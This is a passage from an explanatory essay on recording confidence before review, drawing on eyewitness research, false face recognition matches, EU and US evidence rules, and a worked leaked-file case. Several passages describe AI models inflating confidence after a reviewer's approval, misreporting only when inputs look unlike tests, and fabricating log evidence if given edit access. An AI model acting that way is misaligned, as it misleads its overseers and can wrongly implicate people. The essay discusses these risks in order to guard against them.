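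### What a reviewer can correct unaided

A reviewer can't undo the effect of feedback by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's confidence if the feedback raises confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. Suppose the model's confidence would have been 80% for a correct identification and 60% for a wrong one, but is 95% for both after the reviewer's approval. Subtracting 25 points gives 70% for each, which matches the original average but no longer shows which identification to doubt. General scepticism doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart either.

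A reviewer who sees both figures can reasonably be expected to notice that 85% has become 95% and to look for new evidence that would justify the change. The research gives little reason to expect that she could tell from the 95% alone how much of it came from her own remark. If she resembles the witnesses who denied that feedback had affected them, she is also a poor judge of how much the model has influenced her.

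The legal department is in a worse position than the analyst because it sees only the 95% figure in the summary. A careful lawyer could question the analyst about that figure, but by then she may be 95% confident herself.

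## When a face recognition match leads to an eyewitness lineup

Police who search for a face with software often put the person it finds in a photo lineup and show the photographs to a witness. If the witness picks that person, the police have two identifications that appear to support each other. Yet in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match, a witness had picked the wrong person from photographs, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) published by the American Civil Liberties Union. The complaint comes from a lawsuit by one of the people arrested. Nobody has a comparable count of cases in which the software and the witness were both right.

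### How a face search works

A one-to-many search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera. Software converts the face into a set of numbers called a template. It compares this template with those of all the photographs in a gallery, such as a police force's mugshots or a state's driving licence photographs, and scores each pair for similarity. It then lists the highest-scoring faces, from which a human examiner may choose one. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a Michigan search that returned 243 images. The examiner chose the ninth, a photograph of Robert Williams, and Detroit police arrested him in 2020 for a theft he had not committed.

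Unless the software requires a minimum score, it will always rank some face first. If the gallery has no photograph of the culprit, every face in the results is wrong. Even if it has one, a dark or blurred probe image may score higher against someone else's photograph.

The similarity score measures only how close two templates are, but some systems show it as a percentage, which makes it look like the probability that the match is right. Suppose one innocent face in 100,000 scores 93% or more against a particular probe image. A gallery of 24,000 faces has about a one in five chance of containing at least one such face, while a gallery of 10 million will contain about 100. If the culprit's photograph is in the larger gallery and also scores 93% or more, it is one of about 101 that do. To turn the score into a probability, the police would need to know how often innocent faces reach it, how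 many faces the software searched and how likely the culprit was to be among them.

### Why an innocent match resembles the culprit

Police often suspect someone for reasons unrelated to his face, such as a tip or a fingerprint. If he is innocent, he probably looks no more like the culprit than other men who fit the witness's description, so lineup fillers who fit that description protect him. But a face search picks people because they look like the culprit. As the gallery grows, the closest innocent look-alike resembles the culprit more, while the match scores of the culprit's own photographs stay about the same.

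This resemblance can mislead the witness too, because she remembers the face that the camera recorded. In the signal-detection account, an innocent look-alike has a high match value, which may exceed even her criterion for high confidence. Wixted and Wells warned of this in 2017 and cited earlier experiments in which unusual resemblance led to confident mistakes. They described Michael McAlister, who spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault by a serial rapist who looked strikingly like him. Police had found McAlister through a sketch that the victim helped to make, so the resemblance was what led them to him.

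Fillers who match the witness's description may share only a few broad features with the culprit. Fillers who match the suspect are no better, because if he is innocent, they only resemble someone who resembles the culprit. Wixted and Wells therefore recommend choosing fillers who resemble the surveillance image or sketch that led to the suspect. These fillers will look unusually like the culprit, as an innocent suspect would.

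To find such fillers, the police would need to run the probe image against a separate gallery of people who could not have committed the crime, for example because they were in prison at the time. The other people on the original ranked list would not be suitable because, like the other five accounts in the leaked-file case, they aren't known to be innocent.

### The 2026 lineup experiment

In July 2026 Argueta and colleagues reported a test of how a search affects the lineup that follows. They recruited 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame and showed each of them six lineups. Before each lineup, participants studied a photograph of the "culprit" and sorted eight more pictures into four of him and four of other men, which took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit.

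Some lineups contained a new photograph of the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with a rank-one non-mate, the highest-ranked photograph of a different person in a face recognition search. They searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots of Black men. Each culprit's lineups all used the same five fillers.

When the culprit was present, 54.9% of participants chose him. The table shows participants' responses when he was absent and the suspect-identification accuracy these rates imply at two base rates.

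| Gallery | Chose the innocent match | Chose each filler, on average | Chose nobody | Accuracy if half of suspects are guilty | Accuracy if one in five is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 6.4% | 59.6% | 87% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 57.2% | 86% | 61% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 8.5% | 37.5% | 73% | 40% |

Witnesses chose the innocent match from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the matches from the smaller ones. The software's average similarity score between the culprit and the innocent match also rose with gallery size, from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41, on a scale where identical templates score 1.

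The experiment used only six look-alikes from the largest gallery, so one or two especially close resemblances could account for much of the increase. The participants had also just studied clear photographs, unlike most witnesses. But police galleries can be far larger than the experiment's, and the one that produced the false match to Williams held about 49 million images.

The evidence on confidence is weaker than the evidence on choices. Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries make people more confident in their mistakes. On a ten-point scale, participants who chose someone averaged 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest, compared with 7.5 when the culprit was present. Confidence was reliably higher with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but not than with the smallest. These averages also combine choices of the innocent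 match with choices of fillers, which were twice as common with the largest gallery, so they don't measure how confident people were in the match itself.

The experiment also partly tests Wixted and Wells's remedy, because the researchers chose the fillers by similarity to the same probe image. But they took the 21st to 25th most similar faces in the gallery of 5,000. If the galleries contain a similar mix of faces, such fillers would rank about second or third in the gallery of 500 and about 100th to 120th in the gallery of 24,000. That may be why participants picked the innocent match only slightly more often than a filler when it came from the smallest gallery, but 2.4 times as often when it came from the largest. If so, the remedy works only when the fillers come from a gallery about as large as the one that produced the suspect.

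### The arrest of Robert Dillon

The ACLU's complaint traces one false match from a search to an arrest. It gives Robert Dillon's side, and the officers he is suing may dispute parts of it.

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer later used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator sent pictures from the footage, apparently the officer's photos, to nearby police agencies.

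On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that a search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. According to the complaint, nobody else reviewed the match, and the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

The investigator then compared the images himself, already knowing the face recognition result. He phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls him saying that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage and was "convinced it was you". Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The investigator left the call out of his file.

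On 10 January 2024, another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs. She had worked that night but had been too busy to follow what the man said to the girl. She knew him as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The police never showed the girl any photographs.

Two days later, a search of licence plate readers found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. In his application for an arrest warrant, the investigator did not mention this result, that the suspect was a regular customer, or that Dillon lived 300 miles away. He cited the 93% match and described the manager's choice as "the same subject" whom the sergeant had identified. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August, and a deputy arrested Dillon at his home later that month. Dillon spent a night in jail and faced months of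 prosecution before the charges were dropped.

### What the witness's agreement was worth

Jennifer Thompson's hesitation over Ronald Cotton's photograph was a warning that the police could have noticed. The manager gave no such warning. She reported the highest possible confidence when she first identified Dillon, and the police had this in writing. But Wixted and Wells's argument for trusting a confident first identification depends on a fair lineup, so an accurate record of her confidence did not help Dillon. According to the complaint, the police chose fillers who resembled Dillon, so he probably looked more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup.

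Two pieces of evidence are independent if an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. The resemblance that misled the software could also mislead the manager. Her choice probably still adds some evidence, so the claim in the complaint that it merely repeated the match is slightly too strong. In the 2026 experiment, participants chose the culprit 54.9% of the time when he was present and the innocent match from the largest gallery 20.2% of the time. At those rates, a witness's choice of the suspect would multiply the odds of guilt by about 2.7, compared with 6.7 for the smallest gallery. That is much weaker evidence than two agreeing identifications suggest. Florida's main police gallery held over 38.5 million images in 2022, and after a search that large the figure could be closer to 1, where the choice would add no evidence.

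The plate readers were a better check because their errors don't depend on what Dillon looks like. Finding no trace of his vehicles couldn't clear him, since he could have travelled another way. The police could also have looked for his scar in the footage, checked older footage of the regular customer, or asked McDonald's who had placed the order.

In another case, the same sheriff's office held Jalil Richardson of North Carolina for nearly three months after a false match, until the state attorney dropped the charges in May 2026. Common Dreams quotes the office as objecting to the phrase "police AI misidentification" partly because the victim had chosen Richardson from a photo lineup. If the search had put a look-alike in the lineup, the victim's choice would be a likely result of the software's error.

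### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation may not act on an identification from a remote biometric identification system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes these systems as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who he claims to be. Under *Recital 17*, the Act also covers searches of footage recorded earlier, such as the one that led to Dillon.

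The two-person rule takes effect on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. It won't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police search like the one in Florida could therefore be exempt, even though a false match can lead to an arrest.

### Whether two reviewers are independent

Argueta and colleagues cite research in which professional examiners were right only about 70% of the time when comparing a probe image with the eight most similar passport photographs from a large gallery. As a rough illustration, suppose each of two reviewers wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. Both would confirm only 9% of them if their errors were independent, but about 20% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

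The two reviewers' judgments are likely to be somewhat correlated because both see the same poor image and the same look-alike. The 93% score can also sway both if they see it, and the second reviewer may defer to the first after seeing their answer. "Separately" could mean that each reviewer must reach a conclusion alone, but the paragraph doesn't say whether they may see the score or each other's answer. An organisation could hide the score and the answers, and mix the candidate's photograph with those of known-innocent look-alikes. This would remove these influences, but an innocent candidate who looked most like the culprit could still fool both reviewers.

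Detroit had already tried multiple reviewers. Its 2019 policy required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve the verification, according to BridgeDetroit. The police told Michigan Public that their policy included "three independent sign offs" (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). They still arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, after a false match and a lineup. She was eight months pregnant. The victim's description had not mentioned a pregnancy, and comparing faces could not have revealed one. The case shows that all the reviewers could miss the same false match, though it doesn't show how many others they stopped.

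### Detroit's ban on arrests from a match and a lineup

Under the settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest someone or ask for a warrant based only on a face recognition match and a lineup identification; they must have additional independent, reliable evidence. They also need such evidence before they hold a lineup, which protects people who merely look like the culprit and raises the base rate, the share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) lets the court enforce the settlement until June 2028. Indiana adopted a similar restriction on lineups in 2026.

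The settlement also keeps the human checks. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match, and photo lineups require blind administration. The examiners' report must describe the faults in the probe image and state how many other photographs of the matched person are in the gallery. That number can help expose a false match, because research cited by Argueta and colleagues suggests that if the matched person's other photographs rank much lower than the top one, the person in the probe image may not be in the gallery.

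Detroit police used face recognition nine times in 2025, down 91% from 2023, and one of those searches produced a lead. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match, but nine searches are too few to show whether identifications have become more accurate.

The Detroit policy partly conflicts with Wixted and Wells's remedy because it tells officers to choose fillers who fit the witness's description and to avoid look-alikes found by face recognition. It also bans photographs "derived from facial recognition" from the lineup, but another photograph of the same suspect would still resemble the culprit. A suspect with other evidence against him is less likely to be an innocent look-alike, but if he is one, fillers chosen under the Detroit policy will do little to protect him from misidentification.

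## The argument from witnesses to models, premise by premise

As Robert Dillon's arrest shows, an early record of confidence is no guarantee of accuracy. Eyewitness research nevertheless suggests an argument for making one whenever a model identifies someone:

1. Confidence carries information about accuracy as long as nobody has contaminated it.
2. Later confidence also reflects social signals, such as praise or doubt.
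3. A reviewer who sees only the later figure can't work out what it would have been without those signals.
4. A clean early record preserves the original information.
5. Human oversight should therefore collect such a record and rely on it.

The premises support collecting a record more strongly than they support relying on it, because even an accurate record can contain a figure that had little value as evidence when it was recorded.

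### Confidence before anyone reacts

Models' stated confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the difference is often small and the stated confidence is often much too high. So the premise holds only weakly for models, and how weakly depends on the task.

A company can measure this for its own model. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, used 40,000 latitude questions to calibrate Gemma 3 12B. If a model is right in 80% of 1,000 checked cases, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. With 20 cases it is about 18. Jurors, by contrast, usually hear one identification from a witness and don't know how well she has done on others. The laboratory average of 97% describes many people, and she may be much better or worse.

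A track record applies only to the version of the model and the kind of case that produced it. When the supplier replaces the model, the company has to start a new one. Few companies have solved many leaks, but they could stage some by having an employee download a decoy file from a known account. Staged leaks may be easier to solve than real ones, because the employee has less reason to cover her tracks.

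Copies of a model are not extra witnesses, however good the model's record. Suppose there are only two suspects, and each of two people picks the right one 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so when they agree, they are right 81 times out of 82, or 98.8% of the time. If a model is also right 90% of the time, two copies that make exactly the same mistakes always agree and are still right 90% of the time, which is no better than one copy.

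Real copies probably fall between these extremes. If a flaw shared by all copies causes half of their errors and the other half are independent, two copies that agree are right about 94% of the time. The shared flaw causes errors in 5% of all cases, so the majority answer of a thousand copies would still be wrong in those cases.

A model from another developer may share fewer errors with the first, although it reads the same logs and may have learned from much of the same text. The company can use solved cases to count how often both models are wrong together. If each is wrong 10% of the time and there are two suspects, independent errors would coincide in about 1% of cases. If both are wrong in 5% of cases, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

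Confidence also matters less when the reviewer can examine the evidence herself. The detectives could not examine Jennifer Thompson's memory directly, so they had to judge it from what she said and how long she took. The analyst has the logs, so if the model cites a download by account 4 at 23:52, she can look up that line. If it isn't there, the stated 85% no longer matters. Checking that no other account downloaded the file takes more work, but a short script can do it. When a model attributes a fault to a line of code, she can test that by changing the line and running the program.

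A face match can't be checked this way, so the police need independent evidence. Stated confidence is most useful when deciding what to check first, or when nobody can check an identification in time.

### Approval and new evidence

Experiments support the claim that social signals distort models' later confidence, but the pattern differs from that in witnesses. Models reacted too strongly to disagreement and too rarely changed answers they could see. The effect of praise is largely untested.

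A rise in a witness's confidence after the lineup is suspicious because she has not seen the crime again. A model, however, can keep working on the evidence by searching another log, running a test or reasoning for longer, and its later confidence figure may then deserve more trust than its first. The analyst would lose that improvement if she always preferred the first figure.

Suppose that, after the model states 85%, the analyst adds a door record which shows that account 4's owner was in the building that evening. She also remarks that account 4 fits what she had heard, and the model's confidence rises to 95%. If the leaker must have been in the building, and half of the innocent colleagues were there too, the door record doubles the odds from 5.7 to 1 to 11.3 to 1. That is about 92%. She can separate the two influences by starting a fresh session for each combination and averaging several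 runs. The results might look like this:

| What she adds after the first answer | Stated confidence in account 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% |
| The door record | 92% |
| Her approval | 93% |
| Both | 95% |

In this invented example, the model responds correctly to the door record, but approval alone raises its confidence by 8 points. The analyst should use the 92% figure.

An objection from the reviewer can contain evidence. If she replies that the server's clock runs an hour fast, the model should take that into account, whereas "Are you sure?" adds no evidence. Her approval might also rest on a good reason, in which case she should put the reason in the prompt and not count it again when she makes her own decision.

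Longer reasoning is harder to classify because it adds neither evidence nor anyone's opinion. It may uncover something in the logs that a quick reading missed, or it may only add arguments for the model's first answer. The company can find out which is more common by using solved cases to compare the Brier scores of confidence stated before and after the extra reasoning. Until it knows, it should save both figures. The model should state them before anyone reacts, even if it has already worked on the case for an hour.

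### Undoing the distortion

The evidence that reviewers can't correct for feedback comes from experiments in which people watched human witnesses. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with a model's identifications, so this premise applies to models only by analogy.

It is probably true of the number itself, but the analyst can discard the 95% and ask again in a clean session.

People further from the original exchange may not have that option. The legal department has a summary but may not have access to the logs. By the time a dispute reaches court, the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model. A saved early figure is much more useful to these people than to the analyst.

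### What a clean record can miss

A saved record preserves the confidence a model first stated, but people may still fail to use it. In Smalarz's experiment, showing evaluators the witnesses' early statements made no reliable difference to their judgments. A company can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what it will do at each level of confidence.

A new session may also be less independent than it looks. Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to later prompts, so a new session could start with a note that the analyst suspects account 4. A search tool could retrieve a colleague's page about the resignation. If the company has trained the model on its past investigations, including some that blamed the wrong person, every session may repeat those mistakes.

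The analyst can look for such influences by swapping the labels on two accounts' records. If the model still names account 4 when that label is on account 2's record, it is responding to the label instead of the logs.

Clean sessions don't solve the problem of honesty either. Eyewitness research assumes sincere witnesses, but training may have given a model a confident tone that has little to do with its accuracy. If the model's stated confidence is consistently too high, the company can correct for it with enough checked cases.

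The correction fails if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. If 1,000 test cases contain no deliberate misreports, the rate in tests is probably below 0.3%, but it could be much higher in real investigations if the model can distinguish them from tests. Every clean session might then repeat the same misreport. The company can make its tests look more like real work and keep a record of real cases in which the culprit later becomes known. Neither precaution would reliably catch a model that misreports only in rare, important cases, so the reviewer needs evidence from another source in those cases.

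A clean record is therefore worth collecting almost everywhere, since doing so takes little effort and allows later comparisons. But it makes sense to rely on that record only if the model has been reliable in similar cases and there is no particular reason to suspect misreporting.

### Expert witnesses, instruments and informants

A language model that reads access logs draws a conclusion from records, much like an accountant examining a company's books for a court. An expert witness may therefore be a better comparison than an eyewitness. Other people can examine the same records, question the expert's method and find out how often it fails. The analyst should check the model's conclusion in the same ways.

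The comparison is weaker for explanations. A model's written explanation may have little connection to how it produced its answer. Models that judged portraits, for instance, described skin as too smooth even in real photographs. A human expert can also be wrong about her own reasoning, but a lawyer can question her about it under oath.

A measuring instrument's readings don't need an explanation if the instrument has a known error rate and gives the same reading whatever the operator hopes for. Face recognition software comes close to this standard, since it should produce the same scores from the same image, gallery and settings. Beale and Lawrence (2024), in *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom*, make a similar case for robots, which they define broadly enough to include self-driving cars. They argue that a robot's memory works much like a recording device and is presumably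 not suggestible, so the robot's confidence may be a strong indicator of accuracy.

This is a good reason to trust a car's stored video, but not necessarily the car's interpretation of it. Software could mistake a plastic bag for a pedestrian with 99% confidence even if nobody had altered the recording. The argument fits language models even less well, because they are suggestible.

Beale and Lawrence also point out that cross-examination assumes a witness with motives, which robots lack. When it seems too optimistic to assume that an AI has no motives, the comparison with an informant is useful. An informant tells the police about other people's crimes, often in return for money or leniency, and may tell them what they want to hear. A careful detective looks for evidence that the informant didn't supply, rather than relying on how sure the informant sounds.

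Training that rewards a model for pleasing users could produce similar behaviour without any intention to deceive. The comparison is strongest when the model's own conduct is in question. Account 6, for example, might belong to an automated assistant that runs on the same model that is reading the logs.

Informants can also invent evidence. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. An AI agent with permission to edit the logs could also fabricate evidence, so the analyst should give it a read-only copy.

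Treating every model as an informant would be too cautious, because the reviewer would have to ignore a model's stated confidence even when that model had a good record on similar cases.

### Machine testimony in American law

Under the rule against hearsay, American courts usually don't let a witness repeat what someone else said outside court as proof that it is true. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to extend the rule to AI systems. In Bellin's example, a police officer testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No current rule squarely prevents this testimony. Bellin's proposal wouldn't exclude all such evidence, because courts could use the existing hearsay framework to decide what to admit.

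The model in the legal department's summary can fairly be compared to an absent person, since the lawyers see its conclusion without the conversation that produced it. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the evidence rules for US federal courts, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

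Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* treats the same limitation as a reason for reform. She groups machine output with information from animals and statements by absent people, because cross-examination can't expose the flaws in any of them. Her earlier article, *Machine Testimony*, calls the causes of error in machine evidence "black box dangers". Welton (2024) rejects the view that defendants can't meaningfully confront a machine, and argues that their rights should depend on the kind of machine. For a language model, one useful right might be to give it the same evidence again without the other side's hints.

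### Proposed Rule 707

The committee preferred the comparison with expert witnesses. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. The rule doesn't clearly cover an AI system's output when a party offers it without an expert, for example through someone who only "pressed the button" on face recognition software. Proposed Rule 707 would impose the same requirements on that output.

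The original draft covered "machine-generated evidence" but exempted "basic scientific instruments", according to Law360, a legal news service. An older rule, 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process produces an accurate result, which is an easier test than Rule 702's. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a memo to the committee warning that abolishing the older rule could cause problems for simple machine evidence. The law may therefore need to keep treating some machines as instruments even if it treats others as experts.

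Testimony for the January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules objected to using "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for machines and asked the committee to write separate standards. Other critics feared that the rule would make it easier to offer AI evidence without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth replied that current law already allows this.

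The committee had voted 8–1 to publish the draft in May 2025, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comment ended in February 2026. On 7 May the committee revised the draft but took no further action on it. The new version applies only to artificial intelligence and would require a party to notify the other side. It would also ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate.

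No version is in force. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could take effect in more than three years at the earliest. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a lawyers' group. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI project. Bellin's abstract states that the federal proposal "did not survive" public comment, but this is an overstatement, since the committee kept a revised draft under study in May.

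Even if the revised draft became law, it would not bind a company's internal investigation, but its explanatory note is still useful to the analyst. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules expects judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether its output is reproducible. The note also suggests that an opponent could challenge a conclusion by showing earlier inconsistencies. In the leaked-file case, a lawyer for account 4's owner could use the original 85% figure to challenge the 95%, but only if somebody had saved the original.

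The draft's requirements concern the reliability of the system and its methods, so a party couldn't meet them just by showing that a model's output expressed high confidence in its answer.

### Which comparison fits which system

| System | Closest comparison | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A car's speed recorder or another simple sensor | Measuring instrument | Calibration and fault records |
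| Face recognition software | Measuring instrument, until a person chooses from its results | The error rate at that score with a gallery of that size |
| A language model that analyses logs or code | Expert witness | The lines it relied on and its track record in similar cases |
| A chat assistant that has heard the reviewer's opinion | Eyewitness after feedback | The full conversation and a run in a clean session |
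| A model whose training or role may favour one answer | Informant | Evidence that did not come from the model |
| Any system whose output reaches the reader second-hand | Absent person | The original output |

More than one comparison can apply to the same model. The model in the leaked-file case resembles an expert witness when it points to lines in the logs, and an eyewitness who has received feedback once the analyst has welcomed its answer. If she then learns that account 6 belongs to an assistant running on the same model, a clean session won't be enough, and someone should check account 6 without the model's help.

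## How to record a model's confidence before human review

No published study appears to have tested a complete procedure for recording a model's confidence before a human reviewer reacts, but two methods cover most of the steps. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposed linear sequential unmasking for forensic laboratories, in which an examiner analyses a trace from the crime scene and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's sample. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested a similar idea on AI models, which wrote down their claims and confidence before reading a user's criticism.

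### The procedure

For the leaked file, the analyst could proceed as follows:

1. She writes down the question and the candidates, including any fillers and the answers "none of these" and "the logs do not settle it". She also decides how many runs to make and how to combine them, so that she can't pick the run she likes best.
2. A script puts the question to the model in a clean session with no hint of the answer she expects.
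3. In one output, the model gives its answer, the claims behind it, and its confidence in the answer and in each claim. Beside each claim it cites evidence, such as a line in the logs, or writes that it hasn't checked.
4. The script saves the full input and output, the model's version and the time in storage that nobody can edit. It also sends the legal department a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.
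5. The analyst reads the logs and writes down her own answer and confidence.
6. She opens the model's report and checks the evidence it cites. She looks at the confidence figures last.
7. Whenever she or the model changes an answer or a confidence figure, she logs the change and its cause. The cause may be new evidence, a mistake that somebody found, more work on the same evidence, or somebody's opinion.
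8. If the company later learns who leaked the file, it scores both the first and the final figures against the truth.

### The six accounts, from 65% to 85%

In her original conversation, the model named account 4 with 85% confidence. In a clean session where it has the option to name nobody, it names account 4 again, but with 65% confidence. The script saves three claims with this answer.

| Claim | Confidence | Evidence |
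|---|---|---|
| Account 4 downloaded the file at 23:52 on Thursday | 97% | A line in the access log |
| None of the other five accounts copied the file | 80% | The week's logs, with four hours missing |
| The download was not a routine backup | 85% | None; not checked |

These figures let the analyst check whether the 65% makes sense. If the answer is right exactly when all three claims are true, its probability can't exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest claim. It also can't be below 62%, because the claims' chances of error are 3%, 20% and 15%, which add up to 38%. If the errors are independent, the probability is 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 66%. An overall figure of 85% would have contradicted the model's confidence in its own claims.

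The analyst has written "account 4, 60%" in her own note. She tells the model that its answer fits what she had heard, and its confidence rises to 95%. She logs her comment as the cause of the increase and keeps using the earlier figure of 65%.

The next day she obtains a login record that the model was not given. It shows that an hour after the download, account 4 connected to the company network from outside. She estimates a 60% chance of such a login if account 4 was used to leak the file and a 20% chance if it wasn't, so the record is three times as likely if the account was used for the leak.

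odds before the record = 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86

odds after the record = 1.86 × 3 = 5.57

confidence after the record = 5.57 / 6.57 = 85%

| Event | Cause of any change | Model's stated confidence | Confidence the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | | 65% | 65% |
| The analyst agrees | Opinion | 95% | 65% |
| The login record arrives | New evidence | 95% | 85% |

The result matches the figure from her original conversation only by coincidence. To justify 95%, the login record would have to be about ten times as likely if account 4 is guilty as if it is not. The difference could change what she does, because 95% would pass the 91% threshold calculated earlier for accusing a colleague, and 85% doesn't.

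The factor of three is her own estimate. A factor of two would give 79%, and a factor of five would give 90%. Her estimate also has to account for what she already knows. If the access log had shown that account 4 was still connected from outside at that hour, the login record would add nothing. The calculation also can't correct a poor starting figure. If this model is right only half the time when its stated confidence is 65%, the odds start at 1 to 1 and a factor of three gives 75%.

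### Linear sequential unmasking

Fingerprint examiners at the FBI once wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a print connected to the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes several sources of bias in the case. A database search had selected Mayfield because his print was similar. The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each alone. They also knew he was on an FBI watch list, and those who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

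After seeing Mayfield's print, the first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven points he had marked on the crime-scene print, and the new interpretations fitted Mayfield's print better. Linear sequential unmasking is meant to prevent this kind of circular reasoning. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because of the Mayfield error.

An earlier version of the method let examiners change their first analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues objected that documentation makes bias easier to see but doesn't remove it. They suggested asking examiners for their confidence at the start and using it to limit later changes. An examiner could revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but changing a confident one might require a blind review by a colleague. The analyst could likewise require a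 new clean session whenever the model changes an answer it gave with 97% confidence.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues provide a worksheet for an expanded version of the method. Users rate each piece of information from 1 to 5 on how strongly it could bias an examiner, how open it is to interpretation and how irrelevant it is to the task. High ratings mean the examiner should see the information late or never. In the worksheet's fingerprint example, a colleague runs the search and shuffles the results. The examiner sees the computer's rankings and similarity scores only after analysing the candidates, and has to justify any change of mind. A model's confidence could bias an analyst in the same way, so it is hidden until the analyst has checked the model's evidence.

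*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) measured how often examiners change their first analysis. In the study, 170 examiners each received 22 pairs of prints. The software made them mark the features of the crime-scene print before it displayed the second print, and it recorded every later change. In 90.3% of identifications, examiners added or deleted features after seeing the second print.

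In the only wrong identification, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features late. That fits the theory, but one error is too few to tell how well late changes predict mistakes. Examiners also changed their markings in nearly all the correct identifications, so a reviewer shouldn't treat every change as a sign of bias.

Critics of the method argue that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. A confession does give a detective more evidence, but if the fingerprint examiner also takes it into account, a court may count it twice. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical analysis by William Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker matches, which can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Researchers also disagree about how large the problem is in practice. *Do observer effects matter* disputes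 a 2014 paper that played it down, partly on the grounds that the paper's scoring of cases appeared subjective.

Changing the order of information doesn't always help. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) defend an experiment in which 308 laypeople used a standard scoring tool to judge whether a fictional offender would commit another crime. Irrelevant case information biased participants' judgements equally whether they read it before or after using the tool. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride had objected that the expanded method would have excluded that information. Oberlader and Verschuere answer that psychologists often use such information in practice because they have little guidance about what is relevant.

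The same could happen with a model. If the analyst waits until after the first report to mention her suspicion, she protects that report, but her suspicion may bias the model's later answers just as much as if she had mentioned it at the start.

### The claim checklist and the revision rule

Bui named the Thinking-in-Bets method after a book by Annie Duke, who recommends writing down what you believe, and how sure you are, before you learn how a decision turned out. The model first lists its claims about its work, with a probability and supporting evidence for each. It also lists the options it has rejected, so that it doesn't return to them. It then reads the user's message, decides which claims the message affects and follows a rule.

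| Recorded confidence in the claim | Vague criticism | Specific criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Keep the work and ask what failed | Check the reported fault and change the work only if the check confirms it |
| Below 50% | Ask a question before changing anything if several weak claims could be at fault | Fix that claim and leave the rest alone |

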